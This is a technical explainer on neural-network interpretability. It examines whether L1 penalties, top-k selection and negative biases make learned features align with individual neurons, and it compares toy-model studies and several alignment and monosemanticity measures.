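# Measuring how strongly sparsity mechanisms align learned features with individual neurons

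## What it means for a feature to align with a neuron

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input. Interpretability research tries to determine what these numbers represent. This would be far easier if each neuron represented one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image or text in French. Some neurons do, but many others respond to several things with no evident connection. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes one that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws.

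Researchers often propose training a network so that only a few neurons are active on any one input, expecting it to store each learned feature in one neuron instead of spreading it over many. Testing this requires measuring how closely the learned features match individual neurons, and a high score can have several causes.

### Neurons as axes, features as directions

A layer with d neurons gives d activations for each input. Together they form an activation vector, a point in d-dimensional space where each coordinate is one neuron's activation. The coordinate axes of this space are called the neuron basis.

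A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, though nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the one that says a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular. The circularity matters here because the definition already assumes that features and neurons match in some larger network.

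Most work in the field treats features as directions in activation space. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and strength xᵢ on a given input, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all features. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

A feature's direction does not have to lie along a neuron's axis. A feature is aligned with a neuron when its direction has a single nonzero entry, at that neuron's coordinate. A representation is basis-aligned when this holds for every feature, and partially aligned when each direction has only a few nonzero entries. At the opposite extreme, a feature that points in a random direction in a layer of width d puts about 1/√d of its magnitude on each coordinate, as *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual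 Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out. The model studied in that paper has a width of 1,280, so each neuron would get about 0.03, and no single neuron's activation would give much information about the feature.

### Why few active neurons should mean aligned features

A sparsity mechanism is anything in the loss or the architecture that keeps few neurons active on each input. The two most common are the L1 activation penalty and top-k selection. The L1 penalty adds λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_d|) to the training loss, where the hᵢ are the activations and λ sets its strength. Top-k selection keeps the k largest activations of a layer and sets the rest to zero.

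A two-dimensional example shows why the L1 penalty is lowest on the axes. The vector (1, 0) has length 1, and its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries, is also 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1 but has an L1 norm of 1.41. A unit vector at an angle θ from an axis has an L1 norm of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is smallest on the axes and largest halfway between them. In d dimensions, the L1 norm of a unit vector ranges from 1 to √d, so in a layer of width 1,280, an evenly spread vector has an L1 norm about 36 times that of an axis-aligned vector of equal length. A penalty on the squared activations is the same at every angle, so it favors no direction.

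Top-k selection discourages features from spreading across more than k neurons by discarding information rather than by adding a penalty. With k = 1, the vector (1, 0) is unchanged, while (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0) and loses 36% of its squared length. A feature spread evenly across d neurons keeps only a fraction k/d of its squared length.

The argument has a gap, though, because it applies to activation vectors, which are usually sums of several features. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The L1 norm is 1 when only one is present and 2 when both are. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the norm is 1.41 for each feature alone and also for the two together, which give (0, 1.41). If the features are independent and each is present with probability p, the aligned arrangement has the lower average norm only when p is below 2 − √2, or about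 0.59. Above that, the rotated arrangement has the lower average norm, so an L1 penalty would push the combination onto an axis and the individual features off it.

The features in this example are uncorrelated, and the effect comes only from how often they appear together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active units in a wide hidden layer. Its theoretical analysis attributes the mixing of features in those units to co-occurrence, whereas earlier work attributed it to correlation. A network can also lower an L1 penalty without rotating any feature towards a neuron's axis, by shrinking all its activations and enlarging the weights applied to them.

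"Sparsity" can also describe the features themselves, meaning that each is present on few inputs. This kind of sparsity tends to work against alignment. In the toy-model study, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with ten features and five hidden neurons, using a ReLU (an activation function that replaces negative values with zero) and no activation penalty. For each level of feature sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present on about half of the inputs or more, each neuron served one feature. When they were present on 8% or less, every neuron served several. Rare features seldom occur together, so a network can store more of them than it has neurons with little interference, an arrangement known as superposition. Rarity therefore encourages features to share neurons, even though it also keeps the L1 penalty for alignment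 low.

### Privilege, alignment and monosemanticity

"The axes are special", "the features lie on the axes" and "each neuron represents one thing" are separate claims. Each can be true when the next is false, but writers on the subject often move from one to the next.

A basis is privileged when the architecture, the loss or the training procedure treats its axes differently from other directions. One can check for this by rotating the hidden activations. The simplest model in the toy-model study compresses its input x to h = Wx and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation, leaves the output unchanged because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. The loss doesn't depend on the choice of hidden axes, so it makes little sense to ask what a particular hidden neuron means.

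A ReLU on the hidden layer changes this, because it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the axes, so an activation function is enough to privilege them, as is an L1 penalty on the hidden layer.

Papers use the term "privileged basis" somewhat differently. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, use it when the architecture distinguishes the axes. A wider definition, which also covers axes that stand out for other reasons, is better here because Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found such axes in a part of the transformer where the architecture gives almost no reason for them, and they suspected the optimizer. A privileged basis also doesn't have to be the neuron basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses activation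 functions whose special directions mostly differ from the neuron axes.

A layer can easily have a privileged basis without its features aligning with neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a ReLU layer that multiplies two inputs x and y. The natural method uses the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 and approximates the two squares with straight pieces, so some neurons receive x + y and others x − y. In the plane of those two combinations, x points along (1, 1) and y along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so there is room for both. The ReLU privileges the axes, yet each feature sits at 45 degrees to them. The post also makes the fair objection that one could call x + y and x − y the real features, in which case the layer is perfectly aligned. Alignment is always relative to some list of features, and nobody has such a list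 for a trained network.

A feature can align with a neuron that is not monosemantic, where a monosemantic neuron is one that responds to only one feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and three features with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Every feature lies along an axis, but the first neuron's activation rises for the first feature and falls for the second. That neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features.

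Two features can share a neuron with little loss of information if they are rarely present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a neuron with activation f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 and is present with probability p. Reading f₁ from the positive part of the activation and f₂ from the negative part gives an error only when both features are present. At p = 0.05, this readout accounts for about 95% of the variance of each feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that sharing can also arise by accident of initialisation, even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

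Alignment and monosemanticity are different conditions on the matrix W, which has one row per neuron and one column per feature. Alignment constrains the columns, so that each feature is represented by only one neuron, while monosemanticity constrains the rows, so that each neuron represents only one feature. If two neurons represent the same feature and nothing else, both neurons are monosemantic, but the feature is not aligned. People usually hope a sparsity mechanism will produce both properties.

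### What a random rotation changes

Much of the evidence on alignment comes from replacing every activation vector h with Rh, where R is a random orthogonal matrix (RᵀR = I). This is equivalent to describing the same activations with new, randomly chosen perpendicular axes.

Rotating the activations preserves all lengths, distances and angles. Inputs that formed a cluster still form one, and a linear classifier does as well as before once its weights are rotated the same way. Because the angles between feature directions don't change, a rotation neither creates nor removes superposition. It does change everything that depends on individual coordinates, including the L1 norm, the number of exact zeros, the size of the largest entry, and the set of inputs to which a given neuron responds. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features aligned with two neuron axes. After a 45-degree rotation,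 both neurons respond to both features, though the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. In a wide layer, a random rotation has a similar effect on every aligned feature at once.

Some orthogonal matrices preserve alignment. Reordering the neurons moves a feature from one axis to another, and flipping a neuron's sign reverses the feature along its axis, but the feature still occupies one coordinate. There are eight combinations of reorderings and sign flips in two dimensions, and 2ᵈ·d! in d dimensions. Because this number is finite and rotations form a continuum, a random draw has zero probability of exactly matching one of these combinations. A sign flip can change what a ReLU network computes, but it doesn't change whether features lie along axes.

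### Three families of measure

One family of measures uses the shape of the activation distribution. If features lie on the axes and are rarely present, most coordinates are close to zero and a few are large, whereas a mixture of many randomly directed features looks roughly Gaussian in each coordinate. The usual summary is kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and can be computed without knowing what the features are.

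A second family of measures computes a quantity in the neuron basis, computes it again under random rotations, and takes the difference, here called the rotation gap. Some studies also search for the rotation that gives the highest value and use that value as a ceiling. The comparison has the advantage of holding the geometry of the activations fixed, but it picks up any structure tied to the axes, whether or not the network learned it. For example, an untrained ReLU layer with random weights has many exact zeros in the neuron basis and practically none after a rotation, so a count of zeros would show a gap even before training.

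The third family scores each neuron on how close it comes to responding to only one thing. The scorer can be a person or a language model. In *Softmax Linear Units*, people rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

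Such scores come closest to measuring what interpretability researchers care about, but they also depend most on which concepts the scorer knows. A commenter on the same post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when a system warms and also when two gases mix, so the researcher labels it polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) documents a more ordinary version of this problem in language models, where inputs that seem to show a neuron responding to several concepts may only have a word in common. For example, a neuron that fires on both senses of "bank" may be detecting the word itself.

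### The question for every case

Features can align with neurons even without a sparsity mechanism. Activation functions privilege the neuron axes in almost every network, optimizers may do so as well, and features common enough to warrant a neuron each may align with the axes without any penalty. A rotation gap in a network with an L1 penalty could therefore come from any of these causes. To isolate the mechanism's effect, one can take the same measurement on a second network that has the same architecture, data and optimizer but lacks the penalty or selection rule, and credit the mechanism only with the difference between the two readings.

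## Toy networks with known features: an L1 penalty against a negative bias

Otherwise identical networks with and without a sparsity mechanism are easiest to compare when the experimenter knows the true features and can count the neurons that respond to only one of them. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover artificial features they had generated. They compared an L1 activation penalty with starting every neuron with a negative bias, which adds no sparsity term to the loss. A neuron's bias is the constant added to its weighted input before the activation function, so a ReLU neuron with a negative bias stays at zero until its input is large enough.

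### The task and the score

Each training example begins as a list f of 512 feature strengths. A feature is absent with probability 63/64 and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1, so an example contains eight features on average. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list into 64 numbers, x = Pf. The network is trained to reconstruct all 512 strengths from x, using one hidden layer, h = ReLU(Ax + b), and a linear output, y = Bh. Training minimises the squared error between f and y. The hidden layer usually has 1,024 neurons, two for every feature, so features don't have to share neurons for lack of them.

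Compression makes the task difficult. Only 64 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a 64-dimensional space, so the 512 features interfere with one another. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√64, or 0.125. With eight features present, the interference in a direct reading of any one feature has a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is large enough to be mistaken for a weak feature.

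To score a neuron, Jermyn and colleagues gave the network 512 test inputs, each containing one feature at strength 1. Writing hᵢ(Fⱼ) for the response of neuron i to feature j, the score is

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ))),

which is the neuron's largest response divided by the sum of its positive responses. The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature, 0.05 to each of two others and 0 to the rest has r = 0.9. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic only when r exceeded 0.999, so this one fails. To pass, a neuron's responses to the other 511 features must add up to less than about 0.1% of its largest response.

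The paper gives no chance level for r, but we can estimate one. If a neuron reads a random direction, its pre-ReLU responses to the 512 features are roughly independent Gaussian draws. In units of their standard deviation, the largest is about 3.04 and their average after the ReLU is 0.399, so r is about 3.04/(512 × 0.399), or 0.015. Randomly rotating a layer with 512 perfectly aligned features would lower r from 1 to about this level. Chance therefore can't explain hundreds of neurons with r above 0.999, but something other than a penalty can.

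### Equal loss with very different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues first trained networks that had no penalty, started with biases near zero, and differed only in learning rate. The networks reached practically the same loss, but those trained at higher learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because every training batch consisted of newly generated examples.

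In the run with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999. In total, 513 neurons, about half the layer, were monosemantic without any sparsity mechanism. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how those networks solved the task.

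Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, and polysemantic neurons had positive ones. A negative bias filters out interference. In one trained network, neurons that handled a feature alone did not activate until the feature's strength reached about 0.4, twice the standard deviation of the interference estimated above.

This filtering can change r greatly without changing the direction of a neuron's weights. Suppose a neuron's weights match one feature's direction exactly. Its weighted input is 1 for that feature and varies around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.125, across the other 511. With no bias, the positive responses to the others add up to about 25, and r is about 0.04. With a bias of −0.4, the response to the matching feature falls to 0.6, but for most such neurons no other feature gets past the threshold, and r is 1. The next layer does receive a cleaner signal,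 but the improvement comes from the threshold, not from any rotation of the weights towards the feature.

*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2022) gives a possible reason why the learning rate affects the bias. It studies a simpler network that classifies noisy inputs, each with one informative coordinate. For inputs of dimension d, an approximation to the training process has a critical learning rate of 8π/d², or about 0.0006 at d = 200. Below this rate the bias stays close to zero, while above it the output weights oscillate during training and the bias becomes clearly negative. The critical value doesn't carry over to Jermyn and colleagues' networks, which used a different loss and optimizer, but the same process could be at work in them.

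In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) reported that training image classifiers with a long initial phase of large steps led to fewer distinct features active on each input, with no explicit penalty. They attributed this to the noise of stochastic gradient descent, which stays strong for as long as large steps keep the loss from falling. Their result concerns how many features are active, so it doesn't establish that those features align with neurons, but it does mean that a network without an L1 penalty can still be under pressure towards sparse activations.

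### Starting from a negative bias

Jermyn and colleagues then shifted all initial biases by −1, which silenced every neuron at the start of training. A silent ReLU neuron receives no gradient, so they applied a small weight decay to the biases alone. This moved the biases gradually towards zero until neurons began to fire and train normally. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that the final networks minimised the reconstruction loss alone.

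With this procedure, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, including very low ones. The starting value mattered little as long as it was below about −√ε, where ε is the feature frequency (−0.125 for ε = 1/64). Above that threshold, the number of monosemantic neurons fell quickly.

In each of these networks, exactly 65 neurons remained polysemantic and had positive biases, whatever the learning rate. The number of such neurons followed the input dimension, with 33 for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128. Together they compute an almost linear function that raises each feature's output slightly in proportion to its apparent strength. This helps because a weak signal might be a real feature, so the best estimate is a little above zero. A linear function of 64 inputs has rank at most 64, so extra neurons would add almost nothing to it. Jermyn and colleagues did not know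 why the number of these neurons was always slightly larger than the input dimension.

Positive biases keep the neurons in the band out of the range where the ReLU cuts off, so the activation function does almost nothing to align features with any one of them. An average of r over the whole layer would count these neurons as failures of alignment, even though alignment is irrelevant to what they do.

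### The comparison with L1

Jermyn and colleagues compared networks trained with L1 penalties of several strengths against one trained with no penalty and a negative initial bias. Too strong a penalty damaged the reconstruction, and too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic. The unpenalised network was about as monosemantic as the best of the L1 networks. They report a lower loss for the unpenalised network in the figure caption, but call the losses only "comparable" in the main text.

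The paper is also inconsistent about the L1 networks' initial biases, which average zero according to the text but have the same −1 shift in the table of training settings. If the text is right, a negative bias achieved everything that the best L1 penalty did. If the table is right, the L1 networks had both treatments, and adding the penalty brought no clear gain in monosemanticity. In either case, the results don't show the penalty producing an effect that the bias can't produce alone. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single unpenalised run.

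The two methods may also work in the same way, because much of the L1 penalty's effect on r could come from the negative biases it produces. When a ReLU neuron fires, raising its bias by a small amount raises its L1 penalty by λ times that amount. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore lowers the bias, and does so more for neurons that fire often. A negative bias also tends to raise a neuron's kurtosis, because the neuron outputs zero on more inputs. Training L1 networks with their biases held fixed would test how much of the penalty's effect comes from the biases, but Jermyn and colleagues did not do this. They described the methods as compatible because the penalty changes which solutions have low loss, whereas the initial bias changes which of the existing solutions training finds.

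### What the unpenalised twin has to match

Given these results, comparing an L1 network with a single unpenalised twin is not enough to show that the penalty is necessary for monosemantic neurons. Even if the L1 network has hundreds of them and a twin trained at the same low learning rate has few, a higher learning rate or a lower initial bias could have produced as many without the penalty. A fair test trains the unpenalised network at several learning rates and initial biases, and compares the L1 network with the most monosemantic twin that has the same reconstruction loss.

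Jermyn and colleagues found that wider layers had more monosemantic neurons, but the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked when there was one neuron per feature. Doubling the width can therefore raise the number of monosemantic neurons while lowering their percentage. A negative initial bias made no visible difference to the loss in layers of 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly in layers of 256 to 512, and lowered it in wider layers.

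The networks must also train for long enough. When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had visibly stopped falling, probably because the rarest features contribute so little to the loss. Feature frequency also had a large effect. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which had fewer neurons than features, common features had their own neurons and rare ones shared. These wider networks showed the opposite trend at high frequencies, with almost no monosemantic neurons left once an average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions.

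Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative. On this task, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss, so equal loss is not a general rule either. A negative initial bias produced these networks reliably only when combined with a high learning rate or a slow decay of the biases.

Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, and this loss can favour polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported that neurons could remain polysemantic even in models trained with only one active neuron at a time. Their explanation uses a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, exactly one of which is present on each input and determines the next token. If the neuron fires for one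 feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although its r is only 0.5. Under squared error, both arrangements have a loss of exactly 0.5. The equal losses in the decoding task may therefore be partly due to the choice of loss function, and an L1 penalty that works there may fail in a language model.

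### What r can miss

The score uses inputs with one feature each, whereas the training examples contain eight on average. With several features present, the earlier neuron with a bias of −0.4 can fire even when its own feature is absent. If four unrelated features each overlap its direction by 0.125 and appear together at full strength, their combined input is 0.5, which exceeds the threshold of 0.4. None of the four would activate the neuron alone, so r can still be 1.

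The value of r can also be misleading for neurons that respond rarely or weakly. A neuron that responds to no test input has r = 0, even though it doesn't harm interpretability. A neuron that responds to one feature with a strength of 0.000001 has r of about 0.9999 and counts as monosemantic, even if it contributes nothing to the output. Jermyn and colleagues found some neurons with biases so negative that they almost never fired, and others whose weights were too small to matter much.

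The cut-off of 0.999 is arbitrary, as they acknowledged. With a cut-off of 0.9, the four remaining features in their best run would also have had monosemantic neurons. The measure r describes neurons rather than features, so it doesn't show that the five features with two monosemantic neurons each are not aligned. The extra neuron gives the output a second bend, which lets the network suppress weak signals and still reproduce strong ones accurately.

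### Specialised neurons without a penalty

A more recent study, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026), replaced features with clusters of inputs. It trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and no activation penalty. In the simplest experiment, the inputs came from 25 clusters. Each cluster c had a centre μ and a direction v, and the correct output depended only on the input's position along v. The network did not receive the cluster labels, so it had to learn both which cluster an input came from and which direction mattered there.

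They used two scores. The specialisation score S measures how much of a neuron's weight vector w lies in the plane of μ and v for its best-matching cluster:

S = √(⟨w, μ⟩² + ⟨w, v⟩²) / ‖w‖.

A neuron counts as specialised when S is at least 0.9, meaning this plane contains at least 81% of the squared length of w. The cluster-energy score M is the neuron's mean squared activation on inputs from that cluster, divided by the sum of its mean squared activations over all clusters. M is 1 if the neuron fires only for its own cluster and 0.04 if it fires equally for all 25.

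Abedsoltan and colleagues avoided some of the trouble with idle neurons by ranking neurons by importance and keeping the smallest set that made up 99.9% of the total importance. For an ordinary neuron, importance is the length of its input weight vector times the size of its output weight. Every neuron in the set counts equally in the analysis. The table gives averages over three runs for four activation functions. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU multiply two weighted sums of the input, one of which acts as a gate.

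| Activation | Neurons kept | Specialised, % of kept | Mean M of specialised | M above 0.5, % of specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 0.65 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 0.44 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 0.95 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 0.67 | 71.8 |

To check against chance, Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the weight directions 5,000 times for each network, while preserving how much weight went to the coordinates for cluster centres and to those for predictive directions. Almost no neuron then reached S = 0.9, so the networks must have learned the specialisation, and they did so without a sparsity mechanism. The percentages can mislead, because ReLU has the lowest share of specialised neurons but the largest number, about 610 against 335 for GELU. Many more of its neurons passed the importance test.

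M is also much more lenient than r. The neuron with responses of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has r = 0.9, but M uses squared responses, which raises the largest one's share to 0.994. With a cut-off of 0.5, a neuron can pass while responding almost equally to two clusters. A neuron can also respond to several different things inside one cluster and still have M = 1, so a high M isn't enough to conclude that a neuron represents one feature.

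Specialised weights don't guarantee selective firing either. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with heavily overlapping clusters, no biases and very small initial weights, every neuron's weights approach the plane of a single cluster early in training. Small weights leave the neurons almost independent of one another, and each moves towards a direction that correlates with the correct output. Directions that mix clusters are unstable, so neurons drift away from them. A neuron at the limiting direction has S = 1, but with 25 clusters its M is at most about 0.08, because it still fires on roughly half of the inputs from every other cluster.

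The trained networks had biases, their data had better-separated clusters, and their M scores were far higher. In another experiment, with 50 clusters whose centres and directions were no longer perpendicular, 99.5% of the specialised ReLU neurons had M above 0.5, compared with 65.7% in the simpler experiment. The learning rate also rose from 0.003 to 0.01, because Abedsoltan and colleagues chose the rate with the lowest validation error in each experiment. Given Jermyn and colleagues' results, we can't attribute the increase in M to the data alone.

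## An L1-penalised autoencoder that is fully aligned and still polysemantic

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) describes an autoencoder in which an L1 penalty puts every feature on exactly one neuron. Some neurons still end up with two unrelated features, even though there are at least as many neurons as features. The post, an early report of the work in the workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, calls this incidental polysemanticity because it comes from chance in the initial weights and the network doesn't need it to reach a low loss. A neuron can therefore fail a monosemanticity test even when the network hasn't spread its features over many neurons.

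### The model and its three forces

The network is an autoencoder, so it learns to reproduce its input. It has n input features and m ≥ n hidden neurons. For an input x, the hidden activations are Wᵀx and the output is ReLU(WWᵀx). The network has no biases, and its hidden layer has no activation function, so hidden activations can be negative.

Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. When feature i is present, the hidden activation vector is Wᵢ, the i-th row of W, which the post calls the feature's encoding. (Features were columns of W in the earlier notation.) The entry Wᵢₖ is neuron k's response to feature i, and the output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). Perfect reconstruction therefore requires every encoding to have length 1 and every pair of encodings to be at least 90 degrees apart. With the L1 penalty, the loss is

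L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁].

Gradient descent on this loss moves each encoding according to

dWᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ),

where a factor of 4 has gone into the units of λ and time. The first term, feature benefit, stretches the encoding towards length 1. The second, interference, pushes it away from any encoding less than 90 degrees from it. The third, regularisation, moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, λ.

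### Why one neuron wins each feature

Without interference, the size of a weight changes at the rate (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ. Growth is proportional to the weight, but shrinkage is constant, so the weight grows only if it is above the threshold

θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²).

For example, with λ = 0.01 and ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.9, θ is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005.

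The threshold θ rises as small weights disappear. The length of the encoding changes slowly, so feature benefit and regularisation nearly balance, which gives (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)‖Wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖Wᵢ‖₁. Substituting this into the formula for θ cancels λ and leaves θ ≈ ‖Wᵢ‖²/‖Wᵢ‖₁. If m′ weights of similar size remain and the length is close to 1, each weight is about 1/√m′, the L1 norm is about √m′, and θ is also about 1/√m′. The threshold therefore stays close to the typical surviving weight, and weights below it keep dropping out until only one is left.

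The value of λ determines how long this takes. The L1 norm falls at a rate of roughly λm′, or λ‖Wᵢ‖₁². If the norm starts at √m, then ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ≈ 1/(1/√m + λt), which reaches 1 when t is about 1/λ. Lecomte's script *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding affected by feature benefit* compares this formula with a simulation for m = 100,000 and λ = 0.00001. The formula predicts about 5,800 nonzero weights at t = 1,000, 94 at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000. The penalty keeps the last weight slightly below 1, at about 1 − λ/2.

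Both the formula and the simulation ignore interference. Lecomte and colleagues argued informally that interference starts out weak, because its strength is of order n/m while feature benefit is of order 1. That argument is least convincing at m = n, where both are of order 1. Lecomte and colleagues had no theory of how all three forces act together.

### Counting the collisions

The neuron with the largest initial weight for a feature is the most likely to end up representing it. Since the initial weights are random, two given features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. When this happens, the outcome depends on the signs of those two weights.

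If the signs match, the encodings point in similar directions and interfere. Suppose the weights on the shared neuron are 0.6 and 0.5, and the encodings have no other nonzero coordinate in common. Interference shrinks the larger weight at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.15 and the smaller one at 0.6² × 0.5 = 0.18. One or both weights soon fall to zero, and a feature that loses its weight has to be encoded on another neuron. The post calls this a malign collision.

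If the signs are opposite, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero, so there is no interference. The neuron can end up with a weight of 1 for one feature and −1 for the other. Both features are then reconstructed perfectly, since 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. This benign collision leaves the neuron polysemantic.

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a benign collision with probability 1/(2m). The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore

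n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/4m.

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with n = 256 features and between m = 256 and m = 4,096 hidden neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons was proportional to n²/m, and they judged the constant of 1/4 to be fairly accurate. The formula n²/(4m) gives 64 polysemantic neurons at m = 256 and 4 at m = 4,096.

A second way of counting suggests why this simple estimate works even at m = n, where many features collide and those displaced by malign collisions must move. Each neuron has two places for features, one positive and one negative, so there are 2m places in total. If the n features end up in different places at random, the chance that both places on a given neuron are taken is about (n/2m)². Multiplying by m neurons gives n²/4m again, without assuming that collisions are rare.

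Every such arrangement has the same loss, because every encoding lies on an axis and features in different places never interfere. The penalty rules out encodings that use several neurons, but it is no lower with one feature per neuron than with two. At n = m = 256, fewer than one in 10⁷⁵ of these minimum-loss arrangements is fully monosemantic, so training would have to be biased towards monosemantic arrangements to find one.

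### What alignment and monosemanticity measures report

Katta, a reader of the post, asked whether the features might be poorly aligned with the neurons. Lecomte replied that in the experiments behind the neuron counts, every weight was 0 or close to ±1. The features were therefore aligned, including those that shared a neuron.

We can measure the alignment of one encoding by scaling it to length 1 and adding the fourth powers of its entries. The sum is 1 if only one entry is nonzero, 1/2 if two entries of equal magnitude are nonzero and the rest are zero, and about 3/m for a random direction. The table applies this measure and the n²/4m estimate to networks with 256 features. The numbers are calculations, not measurements reported in the post.

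| Hidden neurons | Neurons with two features | Neurons with one feature | Idle neurons | Fourth-power sum after training | Fourth-power sum for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 | about 1 | 0.012 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 224 | 784 | about 1 | 0.003 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 248 | 3,844 | about 1 | 0.0007 |

In the narrowest network, the rotation gap is about 0.99, close to the largest possible value. Yet half of the features share a neuron, and a third of the neurons in use respond to two features. At m = 4,096, the rotation gap is almost the same, but only 1.6% of the neurons in use are polysemantic. This alignment measure can't distinguish the networks because it is computed for each feature separately and so doesn't detect when two features share a neuron.

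A monosemanticity score can detect the shared neurons only if it counts negative responses. If we divide a neuron's largest absolute response by the sum of its absolute responses, a neuron with one feature scores 1 and a neuron with two scores 0.5. The score r that Jermyn and colleagues used would be 1 for both, because it adds up only positive responses.

Kurtosis is lower for a neuron shared by two features than for a neuron with one, but a lower value doesn't establish that a neuron is shared. If each of 256 features is equally common, a neuron with one feature has an activation of 1 on one input in 256 and 0 otherwise, for a kurtosis of about 254. A shared neuron has an activation of 1 on one input in 256, −1 on another, and 0 otherwise, for a kurtosis of 128. Both are far above the Gaussian value of 3. A monosemantic neuron whose feature is twice as common would have a kurtosis of about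 126, so a lower value could mean either a second feature or a more frequent one.

Another measure is capacity, which is how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) used it to study polysemanticity, and Shi and colleagues write it as ‖Wᵢ‖⁴/Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², with the sum including j = i. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in a benign collision has a capacity of 1/2. A rotation changes neither value. The sharing in this model therefore depends on the angles between features, and no choice of axes would remove it.

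Capacity doesn't explain why the features share neurons, though. Opposite pairs with a capacity of 1/2 also appear in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which had too few dimensions for their features. This network has 64 idle neurons as well as 64 shared ones, so it is not short of space, which suggests that the sharing has a different cause. Lecomte and colleagues left open whether the final state of a real network is enough to tell the two kinds of polysemanticity apart.

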